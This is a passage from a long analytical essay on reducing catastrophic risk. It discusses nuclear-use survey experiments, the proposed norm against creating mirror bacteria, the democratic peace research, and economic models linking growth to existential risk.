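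When the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack was half as likely to succeed, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly judges them by their military usefulness. Some aversion clearly exists, or the first group would have split evenly. But if respondents had considered a nuclear attack unthinkable, they shouldn't have come to prefer it because the conventional attack was less likely to succeed.

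*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) raised the stakes with a scenario meant to recreate President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, and the war that follows becomes a bloody stalemate. The president can order a ground invasion that will kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The bomb kills 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another.

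Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 per cent of respondents approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 people, and almost 60 per cent approved of one that would kill two million, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). The first strike would kill five Iranian civilians for each American soldier it saved, and the second would kill a hundred. But it is easier to approve of a strike that a president has already ordered than to choose one. When respondents had to choose between an invasion and the strike, slightly fewer than half chose the strike that would kill two million.

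Opinion polls had suggested that Americans were turning against such attacks. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that approval of Truman's decision fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* cites a poll from November 1945 in which 53.5 per cent supported dropping both bombs, while many of the rest thought the United States should have used more. The experiment makes the later decline in approval look less reassuring, because people asked about Hiroshima today can condemn the bombing without putting any soldiers at risk.

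Later studies have found much the same willingness but more variation. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on variations of the Iran scenario run online since 2019. It found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. Answers depended heavily on the context and the individual. The research focused on political identity, gender and how strongly people wanted to punish wrongdoers.

Foreign opinion might restrain a leader from using nuclear weapons when the leader's own voters would not. In a 1950 strategy paper, American officials predicted that Western Europeans would be more likely than Americans to doubt the justice of a nuclear war. Schwartz (2024) tested the idea in the United States and India with scenarios that differed only in which country carried out a nuclear attack. People supported a strike by an allied or partner country as readily as one by their own government.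 He wrote in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. He cautions that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no retaliation to fear.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that most of this research relies on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 American presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. In real politics, voters hear about such a proposal from politicians they already like or dislike, who argue about it. In the Iran experiment, the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion. Washington Monthly similarly argues that real foreign-policy experts would probably speak out against a strike as soon as anyone seriously proposed it.

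The surveys also leave out the stage at which a taboo would have most of its effect. Respondents are given a nuclear option after officials have planned it, assessed its costs and put it before the president, whereas Tannenwald's argument is largely about whether officials would take those steps. A president must also consider allied governments, future wars and a place in history, which respondents do not have to do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an American president could use a nuclear weapon without losing the support of most of the public, at least at first, but weak evidence about whether a president would want to.

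But they give no reason to expect better of leaders, who come from the same public. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns against assuming that decision-makers will act predictably or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. The norm probably depends on a few hundred politicians, officers and advisers, and nobody can run the experiment on them under real pressure.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to establish a norm against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed units in its DNA. Chemists can make some of these molecules in the opposite form, which may be useful in medicine because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such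 molecules. It couldn't evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 scientists pointed out that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria often leak through the gut or small breaks in the skin, and the immune system clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed the host, whether a person, a cow or a wheat plant. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them either.

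Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary ones, but they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, says in Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* that slow growth would be enough if few of the bacteria died. For example, if ordinary bacteria divide twice a day and predators and competitors kill three-quarters of them, their numbers stay level. If mirror bacteria divide only once a day but lose just 10 per cent of their population, their numbers grow by 80 per cent daily.

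Adamala and colleagues doubted that protective technology could solve the problem. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but another engineer could undo this fairly easily. New antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The usual strategy of advancing defences therefore helps little against mirror life, and reducing the risk depends mostly on restraint.

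Some of the scientists had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota. She told Zadeh that she changed her mind gradually as she came to understand the danger. European and Chinese agencies had also funded work toward mirror cells. By July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

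Support for the norm spread quickly among specialists. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement calling for ways to prevent the creation of mirror life. Several American funders said they would not fund its creation, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (March 2026) called for clear red lines well before anyone could build such an organism.

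None of this amounts to a ban. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on work aimed directly at creating mirror life, which he considered a simple request. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that scientists and officials tended to think self-regulation would be enough until she took them through scenarios in which it failed.

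Other scientists think the alarm is excessive. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, argues that mirror organisms would compete badly with natural ones, and fears that early restrictions will prevent useful discoveries. Karl Thompson told a workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), that important evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Whichever side is right, the experiments drawn up by Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, are worth funding because they could supply some of this evidence without bringing anyone closer to a living mirror cell. They include tests of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

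The norm has been easy to obey so far because researchers are giving up something they could not yet do. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the organism is perhaps ten to 30 years away. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with treaties, since people readily keep promises that require little of them.

The mirror ribosome will be a harder test. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins cheaply for drug companies, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards a mirror ribosome for a decade and has warned against hasty bans. John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute and signed the 2024 warning, says that the estimate of ten to 30 years would no longer hold if Zhu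 succeeded. Even Ellington suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

### Two earlier attempts at restraint

Biologists often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. Researchers had learned to splice together genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the laboratories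 it funded.

The pause lasted only months, and participants could expect to resume their careers afterwards, but it still provoked opposition. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, complained that his colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". *Mirror Life*, a blog post, relays an argument by the computational biologist Alexander Titus that scientists have repeatedly called for bans on new biotechnology and the predicted disasters have never happened. This record is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, because recombinant microbes still had natural predators and immune systems could still recognise them.

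The norm against editing the genes of future generations failed in a different way. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). Most scientists agreed it was too early to make gene-edited babies. But in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies made the norm less clear by saying that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

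In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had expected a Nobel Prize, but scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Zadeh notes that He Jiankui still expects people to remember him as a pioneer.

The condemnation probably discouraged imitators, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Deterring a second offender is useful in the case of gene-edited babies because the first harmed a few people at most. But a mirror bacterium could spread around the world, so punishing the first offender would come too late.

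### What helps a norm to hold

He's case shows why the number of people able to break a norm matters. Suppose each government or laboratory able to break a norm has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 0.9 per cent with nine nuclear-armed governments and 63 per cent with a thousand laboratories. Bostrom's calculations on motives also implied that persuading most people helps little if one holdout can cause the disaster.

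Few laboratories could attempt a mirror organism today, because it would take large investments and major technical advances. More could try if further progress makes the work cheaper and simpler, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, wants funders and academic publishers to enforce the norm in the meantime. Thousands of biologists depend on far fewer institutions for money and recognition, so persuading the institutions is easier than persuading every biologist. She adds that this would stop only "legitimate progress", and a rich individual or a secret state programme could ignore it.

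Secrecy is much less of a problem for the nuclear norm. Nobody could hide a nuclear attack, and other governments would usually know who was responsible. But violators of the Biological Weapons Convention kept a huge programme hidden for years, and He Jiankui worked in secret until it was too late to stop him. Research may also continue secretly after governments publicly pause it. In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health lifted a three-year halt on funding some experiments with dangerous viruses. So many papers then appeared that Lentzos suspected the work had continued during the halt.

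Violations of a norm against creating mirror life have to be noticed early. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. A detector could help contain a leak inside a laboratory, but finding mirror bacteria in a river would mostly confirm that the norm had failed. Records of who buys mirror-image DNA building blocks would give more warning, and Adamala and colleagues want governments to consider collecting them.

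The clearest difference between the norms that held and the one that failed is how much people stood to gain by breaking them. Nuclear weapons offered American leaders little in Vietnam or Iraq that they could not get by other means or do without. Biologists at Asilomar gave up only a few months' work. He Jiankui, by contrast, thought he would win a Nobel Prize. Mirror bacteria offer little gain. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* identifies no beneficial use for them, and chemists can make mirror drugs without them. The mirror ribosome offers much more, which is why researchers disagree about it.

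That makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. A ban that begins at the living cell would barely restrict researchers, but it would leave a determined violator only a few steps from success. Starting the ban at the ribosome would give more warning, but companies and scientists would have to give up something valuable. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher preferred narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line is easier to defend and makes violations easier to recognise. The best compromise at present is probably the one Adamala and colleagues proposed, which would allow individual mirror molecules but prohibit making a complete mirror genome or the full set of proteins for a cell.

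Restraint is easier to establish early. Adamala could abandon mirror cells in 2024 without closing a company or laying off factory workers. If a profitable industry grows up around mirror ribosomes before a norm against mirror cells is established, restraint will have powerful opponents, and its supporters will probably need laws as well as social disapproval.

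## Does the spread of democracy reduce risk?

Democracy is a standard example of a development that isn't mainly intellectual, because most people who live under a dictator already know what an election is. They lack the power to hold one and make the loser leave office.

Bostrom thought in 2002 that traditions supporting democracy would help in almost all scenarios, while Aird listed the spread of democracy only as something that might reduce risk. Aird's caution makes sense because "democracy" covers several things that may affect risk in different ways.

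### Seven features

In *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, Barnes and Buhl (2021) divide liberal democracy into seven features and ask how each would affect goals such as avoiding great-power war, preventing authoritarian rule and keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading. They also guess how much of each feature would be best for the long-term future.

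| Feature | Meaning | Barnes and Buhl's best level (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Elections are free and fair, and losers give up power peacefully | 7 |
| Accuracy | Election results match voters' preferences | 8 |
| Responsiveness | Policies match voters' preferences | 6 |
| Participation | People vote and take part in politics in other ways | 8 |
| Voter competence | Voters know the facts and reason well | 10 |
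| Liberalism | Laws and individual rights limit the government's power | 8 |
| Inclusion | Nearly everyone has political rights, and decisions take account of all those they affect | 9 |

A country can have a lot of one feature of democracy and little of another. A country that held free and fair elections but let only property-owning white men vote would score very high on competition and very low on inclusion. An independent central bank may achieve what voters want better than elected politicians would, so giving up some electoral control can occasionally make policy more responsive.

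The scores are rough. Barnes and Buhl wrote the framework in about three weeks as interns at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and they expected some of it to be wrong. The reasoning is more useful than the scores because it shows when a feature would start to increase risk.

### When more democracy could increase risk

Making leaders more responsive to voters makes war less likely only if voters are more averse to war than their leaders. Suppose a leader would start a war with a 40 per cent chance of winning, but voters would want at least 70 per cent. A leader who gave both views equal weight would require a 55 per cent chance, so responsiveness would prevent some wars. If these thresholds were reversed, the same compromise would lower the leader's threshold from 70 to 55 per cent and cause some wars.

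Barnes and Buhl tentatively think voters are usually the more cautious side, but note that a leader might start a war to win votes. Most of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's experiment approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, so a president who followed public opinion in such a war might be more dangerous than one who ignored it.

Similarly, responsiveness protects against tyranny only if voters don't want a tyrant, and they may want one most when they are frightened. In *Democracy as a Security Asset*, a review of three decades of research, Merkel (2026) finds strong evidence that feeling insecure makes people more willing to support strong leaders and limits on civil liberties. A terrorist attack or a pandemic could therefore make responsiveness increase the risk of tyranny, just when a country is deciding what emergency powers to grant.

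This is partly why voter competence gets the only perfect score. Better-informed voters are more likely to notice that a war would go badly or that a candidate plans to abolish elections. Barnes and Buhl find it hard to think of ways competence would make democracy worse for the long-term future. But voters in an aggressive country could use better information to choose a more effective aggressor, much as Aird and Shovelain warned that intelligence makes a malicious actor more dangerous.

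Liberalism has a different drawback. Free speech, a free press and independent courts make it much harder for a ruler to take complete control, but free speech also lets people publish knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Writers on existential risk call this danger an information hazard. Privacy rights can also hinder the police, which is why Bostrom's argument about surveillance conflicts with liberalism.

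Information hazards are a good reason for a few specific laws, but a weak reason for less freedom overall. Officials with broad powers to censor can suppress warnings as well as dangerous science. Soviet censorship helped to hide both a huge biological weapons programme and the cause of the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk. A democracy can instead ban a narrow class of publications, such as instructions for making a deadly virus, and leave political speech alone. Liberal countries already restrict speech in this way when they punish people for leaking military secrets.

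### Do democracies fight each other?

The strongest evidence that democracy reduces risk concerns wars between democracies. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) traces the statistical work to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941. He found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

That could easily have happened by chance when democracies were rare. If a tenth of countries were democracies and wars broke out between random pairs, only about 1 in 100 wars would be between two democracies, and the chance of finding none among 116 wars would be 31 per cent. If 30 per cent of countries were democracies, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000. So it matters that the pattern has lasted while democracy has spread. In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett report that pairs of democracies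 became more peaceful as the share of countries that were democracies grew after 1816.

Something else might make countries both democratic and peaceful towards each other. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how unevenly such a hidden cause would have to be distributed to explain the whole pattern. Suppose, by analogy, that a gene caused lung cancer and smoking was harmless. If the gene were twice as common among smokers as among non-smokers, smokers would get lung cancer at most twice as often. To explain a ninefold difference in cancer, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

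Imai and Lo found that, to explain the link between democracy and peace, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. Even if every pair of democracies had it, only about 2 per cent of other pairs could. By this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. Many other pairs are rich or trade heavily with each other, so wealth and trade, the obvious candidates, seem too common to be the hidden cause.

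Other researchers object to studying countries in pairs. If two countries share an enemy, they have a reason not to fight each other, whatever their systems of government. When *Triangulating War* (2018) took shared enemies into account, the statistical support for a democratic peace disappeared. In some of its results, pairs of democracies appeared more prone to conflict than pairs with one democracy. A University of North Carolina summary describes a study of 52 years of conflict that attributed peace to trade and membership of international organisations, and little of it to democracy.

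These results are a serious challenge, but the studies may control for part of the effect they are meant to measure. Democracies may share enemies because they side with one another against dictatorships. They also trade with each other unusually heavily, according to research cited in *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area*, an essay that argues for funding the spread of democracy. If democracy prevents war by creating alliances and trade, a study that holds alliances and trade constant will understate its effect.

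Case studies give another reason for doubt. The political scientist Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought each other, including those between Britain and the United States in 1861 and 1895. According to Democracy Action Lab, he found that leaders were thinking about power and national interest, and he saw little sign of a norm against fighting another democracy.

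The claim that democracies never fight also depends on what counts as a democracy. In 1999 the elected governments of India and Pakistan fought a small war in Kashmir, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Scholars can exclude the case by calling Pakistan's democracy immature, but the war still risked nuclear escalation.

Two established democracies are probably much less likely to fight each other because they are democracies. It is less clear which feature of democracy explains this. Bruce Russett argued that democracies apply their habit of settling disputes peacefully to one another, which would make liberalism important. John Owen thought each side had to see the other as liberal. James Fearon pointed to competitive elections. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose votes, so rivals take the threat seriously and are less likely to end up at war because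 they misjudged it. But Fearon's mechanism could also be dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because once both leaders have made public threats, backing down would hurt either of them politically.

Some of the peace between democracies may come simply from people liking governments that resemble their own. *The Ideological Peace*, a 2026 preprint, reports four survey experiments in two countries. People in democracies were especially unwilling to fight a country that shared both their democratic system and their left-wing or right-wing politics. This peace might weaken if voters came to see another democracy's government as being on the opposing political side.

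### Democracies and everyone else

Barnes and Buhl say that democracies have gone to war less often than other countries, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that democracies rarely fight each other. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* re-examined a well-known 1992 study and found that its result depended on how the researcher measured democracy. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) used data on conflicts since 1948, including civil wars, and found that a country's level of democracy did not predict whether it would soon be in a conflict.

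Democracies may still be more careful about which wars they fight. Merkel finds "moderate–strong" evidence that parliaments, opposition parties and elections make it politically harder to use force. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which promotes democracy, commissioned her review, though she rates the evidence for some of its other findings as weaker.

How much the spread of democracy reduces catastrophic risk depends heavily on whether democracy makes a country peaceful towards everyone or only towards other democracies. The nine nuclear-armed countries form 36 pairs. If five of the countries are democracies and the peace holds only between democracies, it covers 10 pairs. A sixth democracy would raise this to 15 and leave 21 pairs unprotected. Some pairs are also more dangerous than others. A war between the United States and Russia or China could do more damage than almost any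 other, and the democratic peace would not apply unless Russia or China became a democracy.

*Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area* cites evidence that election monitoring and aid tied to democratic reforms can promote democracy, whereas sanctions and military intervention generally don't. But aid is most useful in a country that needs the money and has already begun to change. One reader doubted that anyone could do much to promote democracy in China, and the essay's author agreed. Spreading democracy to smaller countries might still reduce risk. The essay cites research showing that personal dictators are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that democracies release more of their data, which could give the world earlier warning of an epidemic.

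### The dangers of getting there

Mansfield and Snyder argued in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002) that the transition to democracy can be more dangerous than autocracy. They found that war was most likely when an autocracy became partly democratic while its parties, courts and other institutions were weak. Countries that quickly became full democracies were in much less danger. The countries in transition usually started the wars, which counts against the idea that neighbours attacked them while they were weak.

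They argue that leaders in these countries suddenly need popular support but don't yet have to answer fully to voters. Nationalism is an easy way to get that support, but rivals can then accuse the government of not being nationalist enough. Before the First World War, for example, Germany had an elected parliament, but the Kaiser chose the ministers. Its rulers claimed that enemies surrounded the country. Middle-class groups such as the Navy League believed them and demanded tougher policies. In response, the government provoked crises over Morocco to restore its prestige, and each crisis drew Germany's opponents closer together.

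The theory is plausible, but it has less statistical support than it first seemed to. In one version of their test, Mansfield and Snyder checked whether changes in a country's government over five years predicted its entry into a war in the following year. Narang and Nelson, in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, found very few cases in which a partly democratic country with weak institutions had gone to war. The statistical relationship depended entirely on the wars that broke up the Ottoman Empire before the First World War, which are too little evidence for a general law about democratisation.

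Benmelech and Monteiro add a small piece of evidence on the other side. On average, the countries in their study became slightly more democratic in the years before a conflict began. Mansfield and Snyder would expect this, but most of the conflicts were civil wars, and the study was not designed to test their theory.

The danger of civil war is better established. Merkel reports that full democracies have a low risk, while countries that combine some political openness with weak institutions have the highest risk, above that of firm dictatorships. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 statistical studies and found that democracy only modestly reduces conflict within countries. That average can hide the difference between countries that complete the transition to democracy and those that stall partway.

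War can also weaken democracy. In Benmelech and Monteiro's study, a country's democracy score fell by about 3 per cent when a conflict began, and ten years later was 13 per cent lower than in comparable peaceful countries. Governments censored the press, purged judges and suspended constitutions, and these changes did not make them more likely to win. Democracy declined only in civil wars, not in wars between countries, so the damage that war does to democracy can't easily explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

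The recent retreat of democracy in many countries will test these claims. *Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* (2026) concludes that the retreat won't destroy the democratic peace, just as the earlier spread of democracy did not bring perpetual peace. That is a reasonable guess for countries that remain democracies, but the democratic peace no longer applies to a pair of countries once one of them stops being democratic.

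### People who cannot vote yet

Another problem for democracies in dealing with catastrophic risk is that politicians need votes at the next election, and people born in 2100 can't vote in it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, acknowledge this but doubt that dictators would do better. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. In the only systematic attempt Schmidt and Barrett know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, democracies scored considerably higher. Wealth may explain some of this, because most rich countries are democracies and can better afford to plan ahead.

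Reformers have proposed ministers or councils to speak for future generations, citizens' assemblies that consider their interests, and constitutional protection for long-term goals. A few countries have tried something similar. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could examine bills and ask for time to comment on them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another and later abolished the post. Hungary created a similar post in 2008 and downgraded it in 2012.

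Wales has kept its commissioner's office since 2016. The first commissioner opposed a motorway costing more than £1 billion, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, though the First Minister also gave its cost as a reason. These cases show that such bodies can contribute to public debate and that politicians can easily abolish them. The cases provide no evidence about pandemics or nuclear war.

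Gregory and Maheshwari argue that democratic institutions can't fix this weakness. They say that to protect the distant future reliably, an institution would have to be permanent, make decisions that later voters couldn't reverse, give authority to experts, resist public pressure and put future people's interests first. They then imagine replacing the normal features of democracy with these, one at a time. Officials might serve for 20 years or for life, and changing a rule on AI safety might require a 90 per cent majority. By the end, the country might still hold elections, but voters could no longer remove the people in charge or change course. They accept that survival might justify this loss of control, but they object to calling the result democratic.

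They are right about a body with all five powers. Such a body would also be a bad way to reduce risk, because nobody could correct its experts' mistakes. But they go too far in claiming that anyone who gives the long-term future significant weight must want one. A person can care a lot about future generations without thinking their interests should always win. A council that can delay a law for six months and make ministers answer its objections in public leaves the final decision with voters. Israel's experience suggests that voters' representatives may abolish such a council, and democrats have to accept that possibility.

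The case for protecting against catastrophe also depends less on the interests of future generations than this argument implies. Suppose a programme costs each citizen $10 a year and lowers their chance of dying in a pandemic by 1 in 100,000 a year. The American government values preventing one death at roughly $10 million when it assesses safety rules, so the programme is worth about $100 a year to each living citizen. Voters who understood the danger would have good reason to support it for their own sake. For risks this large, informing voters may do as much to reduce them as representing future generations would, without taking power away from anyone.

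### Which features have the best support?

Competitive elections and legal limits on government have the best-supported effect on risk, because they protect against tyranny. Barnes and Buhl are especially confident that liberalism does this, and Merkel finds strong evidence that established democracies have fewer coups and use less violence against their own people. The evidence comes from ordinary dictatorships, most of which eventually fell. It therefore can't show how well these protections would work against a ruler with much more powerful technology, though weaker courts or rigged elections seem unlikely to help.

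The peace between established democracies comes next. The direction of its effect is fairly clear, but it depends on democracy's features being present together, and it doesn't help prevent war between the most dangerous pairs of countries while one of them remains undemocratic. Voter competence is probably beneficial too, though the argument for it is plausible but nobody has tested its effect on catastrophic risk. The case for inclusion is similar but weaker. Accuracy and participation are good to the extent that voters are more peaceful and less authoritarian than their leaders. Responsiveness depends on this most directly, so it is the least reliable feature to promote.

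Donors who want to reduce risk should therefore usually defend courts, a free press and fair elections in countries that already have them before pressing for quick elections in countries that have none. Where a dictatorship is already collapsing, donors may not be able to choose the timing, and funding courts and election officials is likely to do more good than funding a campaign.

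## Does economic growth reduce risk?

Aird's post for Convergence Analysis listed economic growth as something that might reduce or increase risk. Economists have modelled the question mathematically, but their results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. Almost every government already pursues growth, so a donor worried about catastrophe could hardly stop it and would add little by promoting it. The effect of growth on risk therefore matters mainly for judging projects that speed up growth as a side effect, such as aid to poor countries or funding for science.

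In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik gives arguments on both sides. Trade makes people more sympathetic to foreigners and gives countries something to lose in a war. Prosperity tends to bring democracy, and people with stable lives are freer to think about the distant future. He also relays an argument, which a friend attributed to the investor Peter Thiel, that people cooperate more easily in a growing economy because in a stagnant one each group can gain only at another's expense.

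But growth also speeds up the development of technology, including dangerous technology, and lets more countries arm. Tomasik points out that many African countries are probably too poor to pursue nuclear weapons, while slightly richer ones such as India, Pakistan and Iran can. He also cites arms control expert Steven Pifer's suggestion that a weak economy might make Russia more willing to disarm, since it would struggle to pay for new weapons. Poverty could instead increase risk if a government short of money built weapons anyway and cut spending on safety checks.

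### Wisdom per unit of growth

Most of the benefits on Tomasik's list come from wealth itself rather than from fast growth. He thinks it uncontroversial that a richer world will be more reflective. But as in his medieval example, what matters is whether fast or slow growth makes people wiser by the time they reach a given level of technology.

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives when the world economy has doubled. On a made-up scale of wisdom, the doubling adds 20 points through trade and education, and each year adds one more as people get used to their tools and repair their institutions. At 2 per cent growth, the economy doubles in 35 years, and people gain 55 points before the technology arrives. At 4 per cent, it doubles in about 18 years, and they gain only 38. Faster growth would leave people wiser only if it also made them learn about twice as much each year.

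Tomasik leans towards slower growth, comparing society to a crystal, which has fewer defects when it grows slowly. The analogy is suggestive at best, because a society can also get worse while it grows slowly. He gives the example of a new Cold War between the United States and China. Progress in AI may also depend little on overall economic growth. If a slump caused a war and the war set off an arms race in AI, slower growth would bring AI sooner. He concludes that the overall effect is unclear.

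### State risk and transition risk

Whether faster growth is dangerous depends partly on the kind of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Transition risk arises once, when the world moves from one condition or technology to the next. Nuclear missiles on alert are a state risk, because every year brings another chance of a false alarm. The possibility that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was a transition risk, and it ended once the test had taken place.

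Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction between state risk and transition risk to a 2014 book by Bostrom. Gan explains that slowing down adds state risk because the same advances take longer, but leaves transition risk unchanged. A complete pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

Over 50 years with a state risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent. If people make the same progress in 25 years, it falls to 22.2 per cent. If that progress also involves ten dangerous steps, each with a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the steps together carry a risk of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5 per cent. This risk is the same at any speed, as long as people take the same care over each step. Moving faster may leave them less time to prepare, so the last column of the table below assumes that it doubles the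 risk of each step to 8 per cent.

| Chance of disaster | 50 years | 25 years, same care | 25 years, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk only | 39.5% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Transition risk only | 33.5% | 33.5% | 56.6% |
| Both | 59.8% | 48.3% | 66.2% |

With these numbers, going twice as fast is safer unless haste raises the risk of each step above about 6.4 per cent.

People who disagree about growth often disagree about whether new inventions or existing technologies pose the larger risk. In an online discussion called *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader expected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the yearly risk would drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That would be right if nearly all the danger came from new inventions. But existing nuclear weapons would remain, and even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to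 63 per cent over a thousand years.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Growth may also change how much people are willing to pay for protection. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model in which people produce either consumption goods or safety goods. Safety goods include laboratory protection, cleaner energy and even non-proliferation treaties. The hazard rate, meaning the risk of existential catastrophe per year, is

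k × Cᵃ ÷ Hᵇ

where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety goods lower it.

If people always devote the same share of their effort to safety, C and H grow together, and whether risk rises or falls depends on which exponent is larger. Each time C and H double, risk rises by 41 per cent if a is 1 and b is 0.5, but falls by 29 per cent if a is 0.5 and b is 1.

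Aschenbrenner expects the share to rise, for much the same reason that people spend more on medical care as they get richer. An extra dollar means less to someone who already has plenty. Economists measure how quickly its value falls with a number called γ (gamma). The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ Cᵞ, where C is consumption. If γ is 1.5 and someone's consumption quadruples, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to them. Giving up 1 per cent of their consumption now takes four times as many dollars, but reduces their welfare by only half as much as before. The life being protected has also become more enjoyable. Spending on safety therefore becomes more worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

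When a is moderately larger than b, the risk in Aschenbrenner's model rises at first and then falls as people move workers and scientists into safety, following an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth raises the risk in the early years but brings the safer years sooner, and he suggests that we may be living near the peak of this curve. When a is much larger than b and new ideas quickly become harder to find, a catastrophe may be impossible to avert. *Securing posterity*, his essay for a general audience in Works in Progress, argues more confidently that it is "stagnation that is risky".

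There is some evidence that people shift towards safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the example of the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy. Climate change is a favourable case, though, because people can see it getting worse and correct their mistakes, whereas an engineered pandemic might give no such warning.

### Risk that rises and then falls

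Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later built a simpler version of the model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology (A) grows steadily and sets the maximum that people could consume. People consume a fraction x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is now k × Aᵃ × xᵇ. If x stays the same, better technology always makes the world more dangerous, as pessimists about technology fear.

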